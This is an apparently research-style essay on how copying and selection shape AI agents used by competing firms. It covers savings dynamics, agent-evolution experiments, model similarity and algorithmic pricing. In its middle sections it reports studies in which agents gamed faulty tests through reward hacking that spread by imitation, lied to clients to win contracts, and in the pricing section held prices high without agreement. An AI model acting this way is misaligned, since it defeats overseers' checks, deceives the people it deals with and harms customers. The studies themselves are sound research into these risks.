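Beren Millidge (2025), who doubts that owning capital will protect people, is more optimistic about competition in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. Millidge points out that harsh competition produced human kindness and loyalty, because people who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone. Competition also produced a great variety of species. When one becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, so no single type takes over.

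Millidge thinks that competing AI systems could develop similar cooperative values, but they would need roughly equal power and chances to gain from trade. They would also need to communicate, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. The need for rules such as "don't steal" also depends on limits to intelligence, because an agent that could calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it wouldn't need the rule.

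Copying should help with the first condition, because it keeps any one owner from pulling far ahead by having a better agent. If suppliers remember who lied to them, an honest appliance maker may also get better prices than a dishonest one. Its honesty would then be part of a good strategy, and rivals might copy it.

A comment under Carlsmith's talk distinguishes two meanings of "values", which explains much of the disagreement. The word can mean habits that help people and groups survive, such as keeping promises, or goals that have nothing to do with survival, such as making paperclips. Millidge mostly describes the habits, which competition can support if they give an advantage. The strategy-stealing assumption is mostly about the goals, which should survive if they don't make their owners less competitive. The foundation's hospitals are a goal, and they don't help to sell kettles, so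 Millidge's argument gives little reason to expect them to last. Their survival depends on whether the foundation can fund them and still compete.

### Methods that leave the owner's aims alone

Whether copying protects an aim therefore depends on what the method asks of the owner.

| Method | What the owner has to give up |
|---|---|
| Ask for quotes late in the quarter | Nothing that it values for its own sake |
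| Lie to suppliers about rival offers | Its objection to lying |
| Let the agent sign contracts unread | Its wish to understand and approve what the firm does |
| Accept a small risk of bankruptcy each year | Security for the people who depend on the firm |
| Reinvest all profits | Whatever it would have spent them on |

A method can conflict with one owner's aims but not another's. Reinvesting everything for thirty years is no sacrifice for an owner that wants to build one enormous hospital at the end, but it is a major sacrifice for the foundation if its aim is to treat people who are ill now. Letting an agent sign contracts they haven't read is a sacrifice only for owners who wanted to take part in the decisions.

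An owner can sometimes leave out the part of a method it objects to. If the family's agent buys late in the quarter and lies about rival offers, the foundation can copy the timing without the lies and keep most of the savings, unless suppliers lower their prices only because they believe the lies.

The size of the handicap matters too. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and use the same agent, which returns 20% per period. If one firm has a scruple that lowers its return by one percentage point, it still has 46% of their combined capital after twenty periods. If the scruple lowers its return by ten points, it has only 15%. Christiano expects that people's other wishes will mostly be compatible with gaining and defending resources, but isn't confident of it. His expectation seems reasonable when scruples cost little and firms grow slowly.

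### Two owners with the same agent

Differences in saving are the hardest to remove by copying, because what owners do with their returns is closely tied to why they wanted them. Suppose the foundation and the family use identical copies of an agent that returns 20% per period. The foundation spends 30% of its returns on hospitals and reinvests the rest, so its capital grows by 14% per period. The family spends 5% of its returns on yachts and reinvests the rest, so its capital grows by 19%.

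| After 20 periods | Capital | Total spent so far | Share of combined capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 1,374 | 546 | 30% |
| Family | 3,243 | 165 | 70% |

Neither owner has a better agent, better luck or more skill, but the family's share keeps rising, to 89% after 50 periods and almost 99% after 100. Copying has removed one difference between the owners, and selection acts on the differences that remain.

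Whether the foundation has failed depends on what it wanted. By period 20 it has spent more than three times as much on hospitals as the family has on yachts, and its annual spending is still growing. The family's spending per period doesn't overtake the foundation's until period 43. If the foundation cares about treating patients, it may be satisfied with this result. If it also needs to outbid the family for land or match its political donations, its shrinking share is a serious problem.

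Copying can even remove the advantage that lets the foundation keep up with the family while spending more. Suppose the foundation's agent returns 28% per period and the family's returns 20%. The foundation can then spend 30% of its returns and still grow by 19.6% per period, slightly faster than the family's 19%. If the family never copies the better agent, the foundation will have about 52% of their combined capital after 20 periods. If the family copies it at the start, the family's capital will grow by 26.6% per period, and the family will have 76% of the combined capital after 20 periods.

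Christiano discusses the same problem. If AI systems with 1% of the resources devote everything to the long-term future, and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, which is correct if an owner sets its long-term money aside at the start. If the foundation spent half its capital on a hospital immediately and both owners reinvested everything afterwards, its share would fall to a third and stay there. In the example, however, the foundation spends part of its returns in every period, so its share keeps falling.

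In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, such as a rise in the price of steel. They prove that whether a consumer survives in the long run or dwindles to nothing depends only on what the consumer believes will happen and how patient the consumer is, meaning how much they value future consumption compared with present consumption.

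Owners who use copies of the same forecasting agent, and trust it, should have much the same beliefs, so which of them survive depends on their patience. Their aims can still vary, since a patient owner who wants hospitals survives as well as a patient owner who wants yachts. But impatient owners are not protected, and an owner who wants to help people today is impatient in this sense. Survival doesn't depend only on patience in incomplete markets, where Blume and Easley show that other preferences can affect it as well. Real markets are incomplete because nobody can insure against everything, so other differences between owners may matter too.

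Trammell expects saving to have this effect on a large scale once AI has automated nearly all work. If the best AI advisers make everybody's investment decisions, people who persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, will eventually have some of the highest incomes and keep pulling further ahead. Better agents would speed this up. If the shared agent in the example returned 40% instead of 20%, the family would have 82% of the combined capital after 20 periods instead of 70%.

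Christiano suggests that a majority could take back some of this advantage by taxing savers. A flat tax on capital would shrink both owners' capital by the same proportion, leaving their shares unchanged unless the government redistributed the money. Trammell argues for a highly progressive tax, which would take a larger fraction from larger fortunes. In the example, taxing only the family, at 4.2% of its capital per period, would keep the two owners equal. The tax would also have to be global, as Trammell proposes, because the family could ask its obedient agent to find a country that didn't collect it.

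## What happens in experiments where successful AI agents are copied?

The foundation and the family both kept their own aims after copying an agent, but only because the example was set up that way. Since 2024, researchers have studied copying by putting language-model agents into a game or a market, letting the successful ones pass something on, and seeing what becomes common. The experiments differ in what spreads, who copies whom, and, most importantly for owners, whether anyone keeps their winnings.

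### Advice from the survivors

In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a giving game, each starting with 10 units. In every round the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give up. The other received twice that amount. Givers could see how generous their partner had recently been to others, so an agent could benefit from a good reputation.

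After 12 rounds, the six richest agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, and each wrote its own strategy. This continued for ten generations.

When all the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they became more generous and average wealth rose. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o showed no reliable improvement. Even with Claude, cooperation failed in two of five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs.

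It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, so generosity might have risen even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility.

They suggest that each new generation could represent users who see their agents doing worse than others and switch to new ones. On that reading, the owners stay the same and only their agents change. But every agent starts each generation with 10 units, so an owner whose agent did very well begins the next one no richer than the rest.

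### Users who copy better-paid peers

The simulation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis and colleagues, has explicit users, 512 of them. Each user has one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and gives it one of two general directions, collective or selfish. The model writes a strategy to fit the direction, first in words and then as a short computer program. The program then plays one of three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

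- **Public goods:** Each player has one unit per round and either keeps it or contributes it. Contributions double, and the whole group divides them equally.
- **Collective risk:** Each player again keeps or contributes one unit. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives two units.
- **Common pool:** Players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest. If they all take a modest amount, it grows back completely. If they all take twice as much, they destroy it in one round.

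Players know how many others cooperated in the last round, but not which ones. After four games, each user compares results with one random peer and may copy that peer's model and direction. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chance of copying is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(peer's payoff − own payoff)).

A user who earned 0.1 less than a peer copies the peer 52.5% of the time, and one who earned 0.1 more does so 47.5% of the time. The largest possible gap raises the chance only to 73%. Payoffs therefore only weakly influence copying in any one generation, but the simulation runs for 2,000 generations. Users also have a 0.25% chance per generation of switching to a random model, and the same chance of switching direction.

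The results below are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total earnings, scaled from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Group size | Users with the collective direction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
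| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Random switching favours neither direction, so if copying had ignored payoffs, about half the users would have had the collective direction on average. In groups of 64, copying therefore worked strongly against that direction. Welfare in the collective-risk game was 23%, slightly below the roughly 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. That score is above zero because the lowest possible total comes from falling one contributor short of the threshold.

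In large public-goods groups, 65% of users ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini and the selfish direction, the most common choice. When most of a group uses that combination, the group earns close to the lowest possible total. The combination spread because each user compared their earnings with a peer's, and never with what everyone could have earned by cooperating.

### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective users by chance, and such a group can earn so much that others copy its members. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a one in eight chance that all three partners are also collective. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are is about one in nine quintillion.

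Lucky groups don't seem to be the whole explanation, however. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, luck in the choice of partners should have evened out, but the results hardly changed. In groups of four, the share of collective users stayed at 40% in the public-goods game and fell from 56% to 54% in the common-pool game.

A player also has more influence in a small group. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Many of the programs contribute only if enough others contributed in the last round, so in a group of four, one player's contribution may keep the other three contributing.

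The results also depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs, which biologists call the intensity of selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this intensity crucial for predicting outcomes and says it can describe how quickly users adopt or discard agents. When Willis and colleagues made the response four times as strong, only 3% to 6% of users in groups of 64 remained collective, compared with 23% to 36% when the response was a quarter as strong.

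In the common-pool game with groups of four, the stronger response cut the collective share to 12%, but welfare rose slightly, to 94%. Selfish instructions don't always produce bad results. Here, most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which maintain a shared stock well in small groups.

### When the user's aim spreads too

Christiano's argument for strategy-stealing relied on owners copying a method while keeping their aims. In this simulation, a user who copies a peer must take both the peer's model and the peer's direction. Suppose a user has told an assistant to protect the forest, and a peer with a selfish assistant earns more. If the user copies the peer, the user's assistant will obediently help cut the forest down. The simulation can't show whether such a user has stopped caring about the forest or only ever wanted timber, because it records what users want only as payoffs.

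One result suggests that a model can spread without making users' aims alike. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, 43% with the collective direction and 41% with the selfish one. The variation between runs was small, so most runs probably ended with a mixture of the two. Gemini's programs did well in this game with either direction, so users had little reason to switch from one direction to the other.

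Payoffs in the simulation reset every generation, so users don't accumulate wealth. A user who out-earns everyone else for a thousand generations is still one user out of 512. When users are treated as the members of the population, the Price equation's selection term is zero because no user's share of the population grows. All of the change comes from copying and random switching.

### Prompts that survive bankruptcy

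In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied populations of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money, which it could lose, and received 100 for any answer.

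In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the researchers chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that survivor's prompt for a new agent, which started with 1,000 units.

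The agents were never told how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour to earn more. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't told the payment rule either.

The researchers also ran a neutral version without payments to show what rewriting does by itself. Two random agents left each round, and random members of the population supplied the prompts for their replacements.

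| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral population also became more accurate. With only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but Claude may tend to add advice about careful working when it rewrites a prompt, so selection may not explain the whole rise from 37% to 94%. Compared with the neutral result, selection raised accuracy by 27 percentage points in the market that fined errors and lowered it by 57 in the market that charged for tokens. The neutral version replaced more than twice as many agents as the market with fines, so it may overstate the effect of rewriting there.

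Accuracy fell in the token market because it is a *correlated trait*, one that changes when selection acts on another trait. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. Prompts that stopped the model from writing out the steps, such as a surviving one that began "You are a silent calculator", saved money but also made it get the answer wrong.

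The result depends on nobody checking the answers. If an appliance maker's agent used fewer tokens and miscalculated as a result, the firm would notice when it received too much steel. But a firm that uses an agent to summarise long contracts might take years to find out what the summaries had left out.

### How one prompt took over

By the last round of the token market, the descendants of a single founding prompt made up 93% of the agents on average. The figure was 47% in the market that fined errors and 32% in the neutral version.

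The payment rules may explain this. A typical founder lost about 210 units per round in both markets, enough to go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average agent in the market with fines earned a profit of about 70 units per round, so bankruptcies became rare. The average agent in the token market still lost about 60 units per round, so agents kept going bankrupt and the researchers kept replacing them. Each run had about 50 replacements in the token market and about 18 in the market with fines.

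The neutral version had almost as many replacements as the token market, yet six or seven of its 20 founding prompts still had descendants at the end, so high turnover alone doesn't explain the token market's result. In the token market, only the five most profitable agents could supply new prompts. If one founding prompt happened to discourage written working, it would have been among the few that could survive, and most of its rewritten copies would have kept that feature. After a few rounds, all five top agents could easily have come from the same family.

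These agents keep their accounts from round to round but can't change their prompts. In Hull's terms, the prompt is the replicator and the agent with its balance is the interactor, and the two survive or fail together. By contrast, an appliance maker with a bad buying agent could copy a rival's and stay in business. Wealth also doesn't help an agent grow here, because an agent with 3,000 units answers one question per round, just like an agent with 300.

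Wealth has a more direct role in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), where agents bid for the right to perform the next step of a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward that its own step earns. The system makes slightly altered copies of rich agents and replaces those that run out of money with new ones. With a small Llama model, the population's score on mathematics problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average run reached only 43.9%. A single agent with the same model and no restrictions scored 51.9%. Selection improved the population in these runs, but here too the money belonged to the agents, and no owner could dismiss one and hire another.

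### Agents that rewrite themselves to win contracts

An agent's configuration can also change without copying another agent's. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract. Each has a private profile of its true skills, costs and delivery times, but the client, played by GPT-4o, sees only the bidders' claims. A separate instance of GPT-4o compares those claims with the profiles. After a contest, one bidder analyzes why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions once.

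Bidders won far more often after this rewriting. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% of contracts to 48%, and Qwen3-Max's rose from 8% to 44%. DeepSeek improved least, from 4% to 20%. The exact gains are doubtful because, in the contests that supplied the starting figures, both bidders had win rates of 10% or less, even though the client's instructions were to choose one of the two.

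The bidders were already lying before they rewrote anything, but rewriting made them lie more often. Depending on the model, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of contests before rewriting and in 90% to 98% after. The share of their statements that contained a falsehood increased more, from 36–64% to 48–78%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population uses it. In their experiment, one bidder changes its instructions once, and nobody copies the result. Without a population, the experiment can't establish that deception is stable in this sense.

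Lying might still spread well if rivals could copy it. The researchers tested instructions developed in one contest on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all of the new contests with instructions developed when agents were encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won 67% with those developed when agents were encouraged to be honest. A false promise to deliver in ten days is useful in almost any industry, but an honest bidder has to find something true and attractive to say about each job.

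However, the honest alternative still involved many false claims. When encouraged to tell the truth, Gemini and Kimi made more than five per contest, compared with fewer than four without guidance. The bidders also had no lasting reputation to protect, unlike an appliance maker that buys from the same suppliers every quarter.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also copy each other without any owner deciding they should. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that wrote computer programs. Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. An agent could pass by cheating, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault.

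Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

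Catching the cheat did not stop agents from cheating. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents cheated, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the record cheated.

The habit of cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% rate, so a rival that copied only the notes would probably not have copied much of the habit.

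Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Imitation may not explain all of this, because agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14% of the time instead of never. Warnings from honest agents held the networks' cheating rate to 12%.

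An agent's behavior depends heavily on which model it runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If one appliance maker's agents picked up a bad habit from a shared code library, a rival using the same library might avoid it by running a different model.

These results show how a strategy can spread without any change to the agents' weights or instructions. In one experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code instead of pasting a teammate's. The cheating agents disobeyed an explicit rule, so the results don't describe the loyal agents of the appliance makers.

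The agents also could not gain anything for an owner, and they copied an example rather than a better result. Other experiments raise similar doubts about whether agents copy what earns higher payoffs. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes a search task in which language-model agents copied other players' positions 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The agents' copying was less closely related to payoffs than that of any other type of player. An owner who lets an agent decide whom to imitate may therefore end up with a method much worse than the best available.

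Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that cheating spread between coding agents and also led the system to give cheaters a larger share of the tasks. This resembles the growth of a successful firm, except that nobody in the experiment owns the agents that get the extra tasks.

### Experiments that follow the money

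| Experiment | What spreads | How it spreads | Whose wealth lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies, as advice | The richest half advise newcomers | Nobody's |
| Willis and colleagues | Model and general direction | Users tend to copy better-paid peers | Nobody's |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Altered copies of profitable prompts replace bankrupt ones | Each agent's |
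| Qi and colleagues | Prompts | Rich agents become parents | Each agent's |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's own instructions | The agent rewrites them after a contest | Nobody's |
| Vaid | A way of cheating | Agents see their teammates' work | Nobody's |

None of these experiments has an owner who keeps an account while changing agents, so no owner can grow. The experiments can show which strategies spread under a given rule and how that affects everyone's results, but they can't compare selection on owners with selection on strategies. In the example with ten appliance makers, the first firm's share rose to 12.6% during its three-period lead. An experiment that reset every account after each period would return the firm to 10% and record only that its method had spread.

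*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested agents with lasting accounts but no copying. Three Claude agents bet against each other for 40 rounds, each receiving a signal about the same hidden fact. One agent's signal was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time, and the third's was wrong 25% of the time. The best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. If each agent stands for an owner, this is an extreme form of selection on owners.

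Qian also gave two agents identical information, expecting them to finish equally rich. They did in only two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents often bet everything on one outcome, so a single round in which they happened to bet differently could permanently ruin one of them. Owners with identical agents can therefore end up with very unequal wealth through luck alone, at least if the agents take such large risks.

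*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) compares successful traders in joke cryptocurrencies with traders who copy their every purchase. Each purchase raises the price, so even someone who copies it immediately and exactly pays more than the original trader. The copiers' average returns were consistently lower. The study measures what copying costs but doesn't track how the traders' shares of the total money change over time.

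In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents' owners were real people, who told Claude what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how to negotiate. Their agents then made deals with each other, and the participants met to exchange the goods. Some markets mixed agents running the Opus model and agents running Haiku. But Anthropic assigned the agents, so a participant with a worse one couldn't copy a better one.

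A theoretical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) separates people from their agents in another way. People with different moral preferences choose which kind of AI will act for them, and the resulting payoffs change which kinds of people become common. The mix of preferences in the population can shift even if no individual's preferences do. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, the mix can shift only if individual users change direction.

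Researchers could combine these designs. Each owner would have an account that carried over between rounds, and richer owners could run more agents. Owners could replace their agents at any time without losing their money, and could copy a rival's model without copying its direction. Some runs would block copying and others would even out the owners' earnings, which would show how much copying and differences in earnings each contributed to the spread of a strategy. A neutral version with random copying would reveal any bias in how agents rewrite prompts.

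Such an experiment would have to run for a long time. In the simulated town of *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), the agents' wealth ranking had barely changed after two weeks (its correlation with the starting ranking was 0.96), but after 26 weeks the correlation had fallen to 0.75. A short experiment could also miss most of the effect of growth. In the appliance example without copying, the first firm made most of its gain in share after the third period.

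## How alike do rivals' agents become, and what does that do to the market?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, the descendants of one founding prompt displaced nearly all the others. The ten appliance makers' buying agents could become just as alike if nine firms copied the most successful agent. They could also become alike without copying, if all ten firms rent the same model or independently discover late-quarter buying.

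Several kinds of evidence could tell these causes apart.

| Evidence | Copying a winner | Same supplier | Same best answer, found separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Others change after one firm does well | A vendor's customers all change when it updates the model | Firms change at unrelated times |
| Mistakes | Copies repeat the winner's mistakes | The vendor's customers share mistakes | Firms mostly make different mistakes |
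| Effect of hiding rivals' results | Likeness stops spreading | None | None |
| Effect of rewarding firms for being different | Firms copy whichever unusual firm does best | Agents may stay alike | Agents move apart |

Mistakes are probably the most useful evidence. Two students who hand in the same correct answer may each have worked it out alone, but if they hand in the same strange wrong answer, one probably copied the other or both used the same faulty textbook.

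The causes can overlap. Even firms with different vendors can have agents with a common source, because the vendors may have trained their models on the same web pages, or one may have distilled the other's model.

### How alike language models are

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a range of phone cases. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and measured how close the answers were in meaning. On their scale, identical answers score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. When two different models answered the same request, their answers scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their phone case descriptions.

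Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone. They compared answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity score of about 0.7, which means that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

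Some likeness remains after this correction. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study has reliable human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers in a small trial but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them.

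In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection of test results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. These models are now old, and Spiro could not separate the effects of shared training data, similar training methods and similar designs.

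### What the shared mistakes reveal about causes

Kim and colleagues tried to separate some of the causes of shared errors statistically. In the Hugging Face collection, other things being equal, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture did so 7.6 points more often. Both results are consistent with shared errors coming from a common source.

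More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. In the Helm collection, the rate was about 13.5 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Models therefore seem to become more alike as they improve, even when different companies make them. Independent discovery of the best answer can't fully explain this, since the shared answers were wrong. The best models may have trained on much the same text, or they may miss only the most misleading questions.

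*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines the second possibility. Many models that have nothing in common may give the same wrong answer to a question because that answer looks plausible. When the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But this correction can hide real likeness. In an analysis of OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed alike, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. Adding models from other companies for comparison made the likeness reappear. In the more varied Hugging Face collection, two clusters remained. They matched the models' origins, such as a shared developer or model family, better than they matched skill in particular subjects. That is fairly good evidence of common sources, though nobody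 can yet reliably estimate how much each cause contributes.

These tests also compare only models, not the whole configurations that rival firms run. Two appliance makers that use the same model may still buy differently if one agent has ten years of invoices and the other has none.

### How the number of users matters

In an industry of ten firms, a steel supplier loses one customer if one firm's agent wrongly marks it as unreliable, but it loses all ten if every firm's agent has the same fault.

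Kim and colleagues simulated this problem in hiring. Up to 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms chose their language models at random from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used one model and it always produced the same ranking, the figure would be 75%.

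Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Similarity among the models also helped the applicants they rated highly, who could choose among offers from several firms. In a simulated market where each firm had one vacancy, firms were most likely to hire the best applicants when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models made rather similar mistakes, so greater accuracy can outweigh some loss of variety. Of the arrangements that used language models, sharing a single model was the worst for firms.

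Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that overall welfare can fall when every firm adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than every alternative available to each firm, a result summarised in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026). Each firm makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes now coincide with its rivals'.

### Why copying the most profitable rival can lower prices

Copying can also change prices. Suppose each of the ten appliance makers decides how many kettles to make per month. A kettle costs $10 to make, and every kettle sells for $120 minus $1 for each thousand kettles the ten firms sell in total.

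At first, each firm makes 10,000 kettles. The price is $20, and each firm earns $100,000. No firm can earn more by changing only its own output. Then the firms start copying whichever firm earned the most last month.

1. One firm experiments and makes 11,000 kettles. The price falls to $19, so it earns 11,000 × $9 = $99,000.
2. Each of the other nine still sells 10,000 kettles and earns $90,000. The experiment has cost the first firm $1,000, but it has cost each rival $10,000.
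3. The first firm is now the most profitable, so the others copy it. When all ten make 11,000 kettles, the price falls to $10 and nobody makes a profit.

The firms then stay at 11,000 kettles each. If one makes 12,000, the price drops to $9 and that firm loses $12,000, while the others lose $11,000 each. If it goes back to 10,000, the price rises to $11 and it earns $10,000, while the others earn $11,000 each. Either way, the firm that changes its output does worse than its rivals, so they see no reason to copy it.

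Vega-Redondo (1996) proved a general version of this result. If firms tend to copy success and occasionally experiment, in the long run they all produce as much as they would in a perfectly competitive market. In the version the economist Burkhard Schipper describes, firms copy one of the most successful producers of the previous round, but not all of them adjust in every round. Every kettle brings in the same profit whoever makes it, so as long as the price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. Copying the most profitable firm therefore means copying the biggest producer. The new strategy spreads to all ten firms and leaves them all poorer, including the firm that started it, while customers get cheaper kettles.

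The result depends on which other firms each firm can see. Suppose each appliance maker could see only kettle makers in other countries with identical markets. A firm that made 11,000 kettles would earn $99,000, while a foreign firm in a market where every firm had stayed at 10,000 would earn $100,000. Copying the best earner would then favour the lower output.

In *Imitation*, a 2003 working paper published in final form in 2007, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler found that earlier theories of imitation disagreed mainly because they made different assumptions about what information firms had. Whom a firm copies matters more than the exact rule it uses. They then ran a laboratory experiment that varied what people could observe, and their theory predicted the differences in behaviour well.

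The theorem also requires firms to have identical costs. Suppose one of ten kettle makers has monthly costs $20,000 lower than the others' because it owns its factory. If each firm is making 10,000 kettles and this one cuts back to 9,000, the price rises to $21. The firm earns $119,000 and the others earn $110,000, so they copy its smaller output, even though it earned more because of its lower costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that even a tiny difference in costs can keep firms from settling at the competitive output. Yet when they tested this on people, the competitive output still predicted the results well.

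### When similar pricing software raises prices

The firms in Vega-Redondo's model look back one round and don't consider how their rivals will react. Pricing software can keep a record of what happened after earlier price cuts and respond to new ones at once. A firm gains little from cutting its price if a rival will match the cut immediately.

The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because adopters may differ from other stations anyway, they used decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that adoption raised profit margins by 9%, but only where a station had local competitors.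 In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that the brands or software companies had behaved anticompetitively.

Language-model agents can also keep prices high without an agreement. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four firms set prices for 200 periods. Each used a language model given only basic facts about the market and instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination. Lee measured how much of the possible extra profit the firms captured, on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for the joint profit of a monopoly.

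| Model used by all four firms | Extra profit captured |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT firms failed because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. All four models were their companies' cheapest and used little or no reasoning, so more capable models may behave differently.

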